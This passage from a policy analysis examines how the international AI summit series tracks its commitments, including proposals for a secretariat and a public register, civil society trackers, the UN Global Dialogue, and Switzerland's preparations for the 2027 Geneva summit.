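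The second paper came out in July 2026. By then governments had announced hosts through 2028, which was progress toward the early selection of hosts that the first paper had recommended. But Velasco and colleagues found that the series still relied on "informal governance structures, host-driven agendas, and an ad hoc secretariat", and that this limited its long-term effect on policy. They welcomed the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi but did not want it to displace steady work on frontier AI.

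Both papers recommend much the same remedies. The reasons and costs below come mainly from the first.

| Remedy | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A small lasting secretariat that works with each host's own team | Keeps records and follows up on promises | Needs funding and a home that the main countries trust |
| Two tracks, one for the governance of advanced AI and one for its public benefits | A small core group can agree more easily, while many more countries join the second track | Most countries have no say in the first track, and any entry criteria will be disputed |
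| Agendas that successive hosts plan together | Unfinished subjects stay on the agenda | Hosts have less freedom, and large countries may dominate |
| Technical meetings between the annual summits | Officials and experts can check progress and discuss new evidence | More meetings to organise, and a risk of a two-tier system |

Under such a system, the secretariat would have recorded the Seoul plan on thresholds together with its deadline. At a technical meeting before Paris, officials would have noticed that there was no draft. The British, South Korean and French hosts could then have asked a few governments to write one, or proposed that the ministers abandon the plan.

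The system has a large loophole, however. In the first paper, Velasco and colleagues leave hosts with "final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host in India's position would have had to discuss the thresholds with the core group but could still have left them out of the declaration. A stricter rule might make governments less willing to host, and Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that political will matters more than any particular design.

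Finding a host for the secretariat would also be hard. The OECD already hosts the secretariat of GPAI, the intergovernmental AI partnership, but China is not an OECD member. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but the United States opposes a UN role in governing AI. A small unit that moves from host to host would avoid this dispute, but somebody would still have to pay its staff and keep them on when the host changes.

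The proposed core group is the most contentious part. The first paper suggests 15 countries and the EU as possible members, including the United States, China, India and the UAE. None is in Africa or Latin America. Only core members could bid to host, and Switzerland is not on the list. If governments had adopted the list in 2025, they would have had to add Switzerland before it could host the 2027 summit. Periodic review of the criteria would have allowed this, but the example shows how quickly a fixed membership can become out of date.

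### Who wrote the proposals

Several of the writers work for institutions that would benefit from these changes. Yoshua Bengio, who contributed to both papers, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the first paper proposes technical meetings where governments would discuss that report. Benjamin Prud'homme, who also contributed to both, was a vice-president at Mila, which shares the Report's secretariat. Henry de Zoete, one of the first paper's main authors, led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit and helped negotiate for the UK in Seoul.

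Two contributors to the first paper, Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, worked at Google DeepMind. The paper recommends that leading AI companies take part in the core track, possibly as observers. It lists everyone's affiliation and states that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

These interests are a reason to be careful with the remedies, especially the plan to give AI companies a place in the small group. They are less of a reason to doubt the diagnosis, because critics with quite different priorities have reached the same conclusion. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, write for civil society and want the summits to focus more on human rights and the needs of poorer countries, but they also object to the lack of a secretariat, a multi-year agenda and any way to check what became of earlier promises.

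Two of these critics, who work at the National Law University in Delhi, generally welcome the Indian summit's themes but point out that the New Delhi Declaration has no mechanism for tracking its own voluntary initiatives. The Trusted AI Commons and the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI could therefore disappear from the agenda as the thresholds did. Hickok and colleagues already worry that the needs of poorer countries will get less attention once the summit returns to Europe. India has as much to gain from better record-keeping as the governments that care most about frontier safety.

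### The case for a loose series

One reasonable argument against making the series more formal is that summits are expensive, and a government is more likely to pay for one that serves its own purposes. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published before the New Delhi meeting, described it as an attempt to position India as an alternative to the United States and China in technology cooperation. India would have had less reason to hold such a large event if a committee had written most of the agenda. Velasco and colleagues also accept that too many rules could deter countries.

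A loose series of summits can also admit new countries easily. If governments had set up a secretariat after Bletchley to carry out its agenda, the 41 New Delhi signatories that had no part in the earlier promises would have found most priorities already fixed. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from an American research group, criticises the Declaration for its lack of follow-through but credits the summit with giving countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia a central place in the conversation. It also argues that the summits were never meant to produce binding standards and have done better at producing practical results, such as the British safety institute.

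Some promises should be dropped, because AI has changed a great deal since 2023 and a test or threshold that ministers planned then may no longer be useful. A secretariat whose job is to follow up old promises might keep asking for work that nobody needs.

The argument about stale promises is weaker than it looks, because governments can only decide to drop a promise if they remember making it. The thresholds stopped appearing in the summit texts, but no summit has announced that they were a bad idea or that another body would handle them. A short public list of promises would let each new host close old ones and explain why, without limiting its choice of new subjects.

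The arguments about hosts and newcomers are stronger, but they mostly count against a powerful secretariat and a closed core group, not against keeping a record. The Report and the Network of safety institutes each have their own staff or coordinator and have kept going without a summit secretariat, so it may be enough to make a particular government or organisation responsible for each promise.

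The G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, has no permanent secretariat, and its small support team changes with each presidency. But since 2010 its members have published reports on whether they are keeping their development promises, such as those on health and food security. A working group of their own officials prepares these reports. Governments are likely to assess themselves generously, but they at least have to say what they promised, and outsiders can then dispute the assessment. The countries that agreed on testing at Bletchley could publish a similar report of a few pages each year.

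Participants in the May 2026 workshop similarly proposed a public register that names who is responsible for each commitment and by when, with a review between summits and some independent monitoring. One model they discussed was the traffic-light system that some groups use to follow up on the UN's reviews of countries' human rights records. Such a register would have shown ministers, on the day they signed the Seoul plan on thresholds, that the plan had a deadline of February 2025 but named no one responsible for meeting it.

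The workshop brought together more than 65 people from civil society, research, business and government. Some participants suggested basing a stronger mechanism on the accountability procedures of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes privacy and free expression in the technology industry. But they thought a simple tracker was a more realistic start. The Initiative helped run the workshop, so its account is not neutral.

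### The outside trackers

Between summits, outsiders keep what record there is. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, a civil society project, checked the companies' promises after the February 2025 deadline. It found that six firms had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The project could check these promises because they were specific and had a deadline. The results cover only companies, so they do not show whether governments kept their promises on thresholds or testing.

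After New Delhi, Partnership on AI made a much broader promise, to track progress on past and future summit commitments. According to its *Building Momentum*, this would let people see what governments had agreed at all four summits and "exactly where we stand on implementation". No other organisation appears to have offered to do this for the whole series.

The same announcement shows how easily commitments can be misreported. It says the New Delhi Declaration emphasizes transparency and data about how people use AI. The Declaration does not mention transparency, and the promise about usage data is in the companies' separate pledge, for which governments are not responsible.

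In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub and invited organisations to document their work on making AI trustworthy, their progress and its effects. Early contributors include the BBC's commercial content studio and a series of meetings on AI for middle powers run by the think tank New America. An annual report will assess the material using a method that people from several sectors help to design.

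The hub does not yet fulfil the February promise. It is mainly a collection of actions that organisations have chosen to report. The announcement also says the hub "will begin to track actions emerging from international summits", but does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or any particular commitment. The public will not have access until spring 2027.

A collection of reported actions cannot replace a list of promises, because it has no entry for work that nobody did. If fifty organisations described their training courses and testing tools while no government did anything about thresholds, visitors to the hub would see fifty examples of progress. A list based on the Seoul texts would show them that one promise was more than two years overdue. Partnership on AI could still add such a list before the Geneva summit, which would make the hub much more useful for holding governments to account.

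It would also need to show that it can criticise its own supporters. Its partners include AI companies, and partners are helping to fund the project. This is less of a problem when it tracks governments than when it tracks companies, but the summit promises involve both.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN now has a regular meeting that could take over some of this work. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Unlike the summit series, the Dialogue is open to every UN member and has a joint secretariat, made up of the Secretary-General's office, the UN's office for digital technologies, the ITU and UNESCO (United Nations, 2026). The UN's scientific panel on AI reports to the Dialogue each year.

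So far the Dialogue has been a place for discussion. Recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary of its first meeting included unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The Dialogue has no mandate to check whether promises made at the AI summits are kept, and many of its members never made any. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the Dialogue. DFRLab considered this omission particularly striking because the UN had designed the Dialogue as a central venue for governments.

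Some participants in the May workshop wanted to link summit commitments to the Dialogue, so that governments would have to account for them there. This would avoid the cost of a new institution, but the United States would probably resist it. It might be more realistic for the Dialogue to concentrate on access and development, on which every country should have a say, and for the summits to return to the most capable models. Velasco and colleagues argued in 2025 that no other international forum was devoted to those models, and the launch of the Dialogue has strengthened that argument.

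### What Switzerland has announced for Geneva

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo centre, where the Dialogue also met. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs.

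The word "safe" is therefore back in the host's description of its summit, although India also used it in its papers and it still disappeared from the Declaration. The Swiss phrase is also about the use of AI, whereas the Bletchley and Seoul promises were mostly about the models themselves. The announcement does not mention frontier models, testing before release or risk thresholds. But OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, explains that the priorities are meant to be open enough to take account of new developments, so these subjects could be added if the Swiss or other governments want them.

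Switzerland has said more about continuity than India did. In New Delhi, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised that his country would "build on the outcomes" of all four earlier summits, according to the text of his speech, *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026). Swiss officials told the May workshop that they wanted to establish continuity for the results of the series without duplicating the UN Dialogue, and that they were considering how to give the series a more permanent form. None of this commits Switzerland to reviewing any particular promise, and the government's August announcement does not mention earlier commitments.

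The Swiss have not announced a progress report, a register or a secretariat, but they have been gathering ideas. One consultation received 55 written submissions, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), and the organisers sent the results to a Swiss government platform in April. Governments, companies and civil society groups can hold preparatory events under the name "Road to Geneva". A delegation that wants the summit to begin with a review of earlier promises could use one of these events to draft that review.

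Public signs so far suggest that Switzerland will keep much of the Indian agenda. When the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the summit's dates at the UN Dialogue, he named the participation of developing countries as one of its priorities, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The dangers he mentioned were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. At an official preparatory event in Bengaluru, Indian and Swiss participants discussed data sharing, the energy use of data centres and access to computing power, as Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* reported on 2 December 2026. That article does not mention safety testing or any of the Bletchley or Seoul promises.
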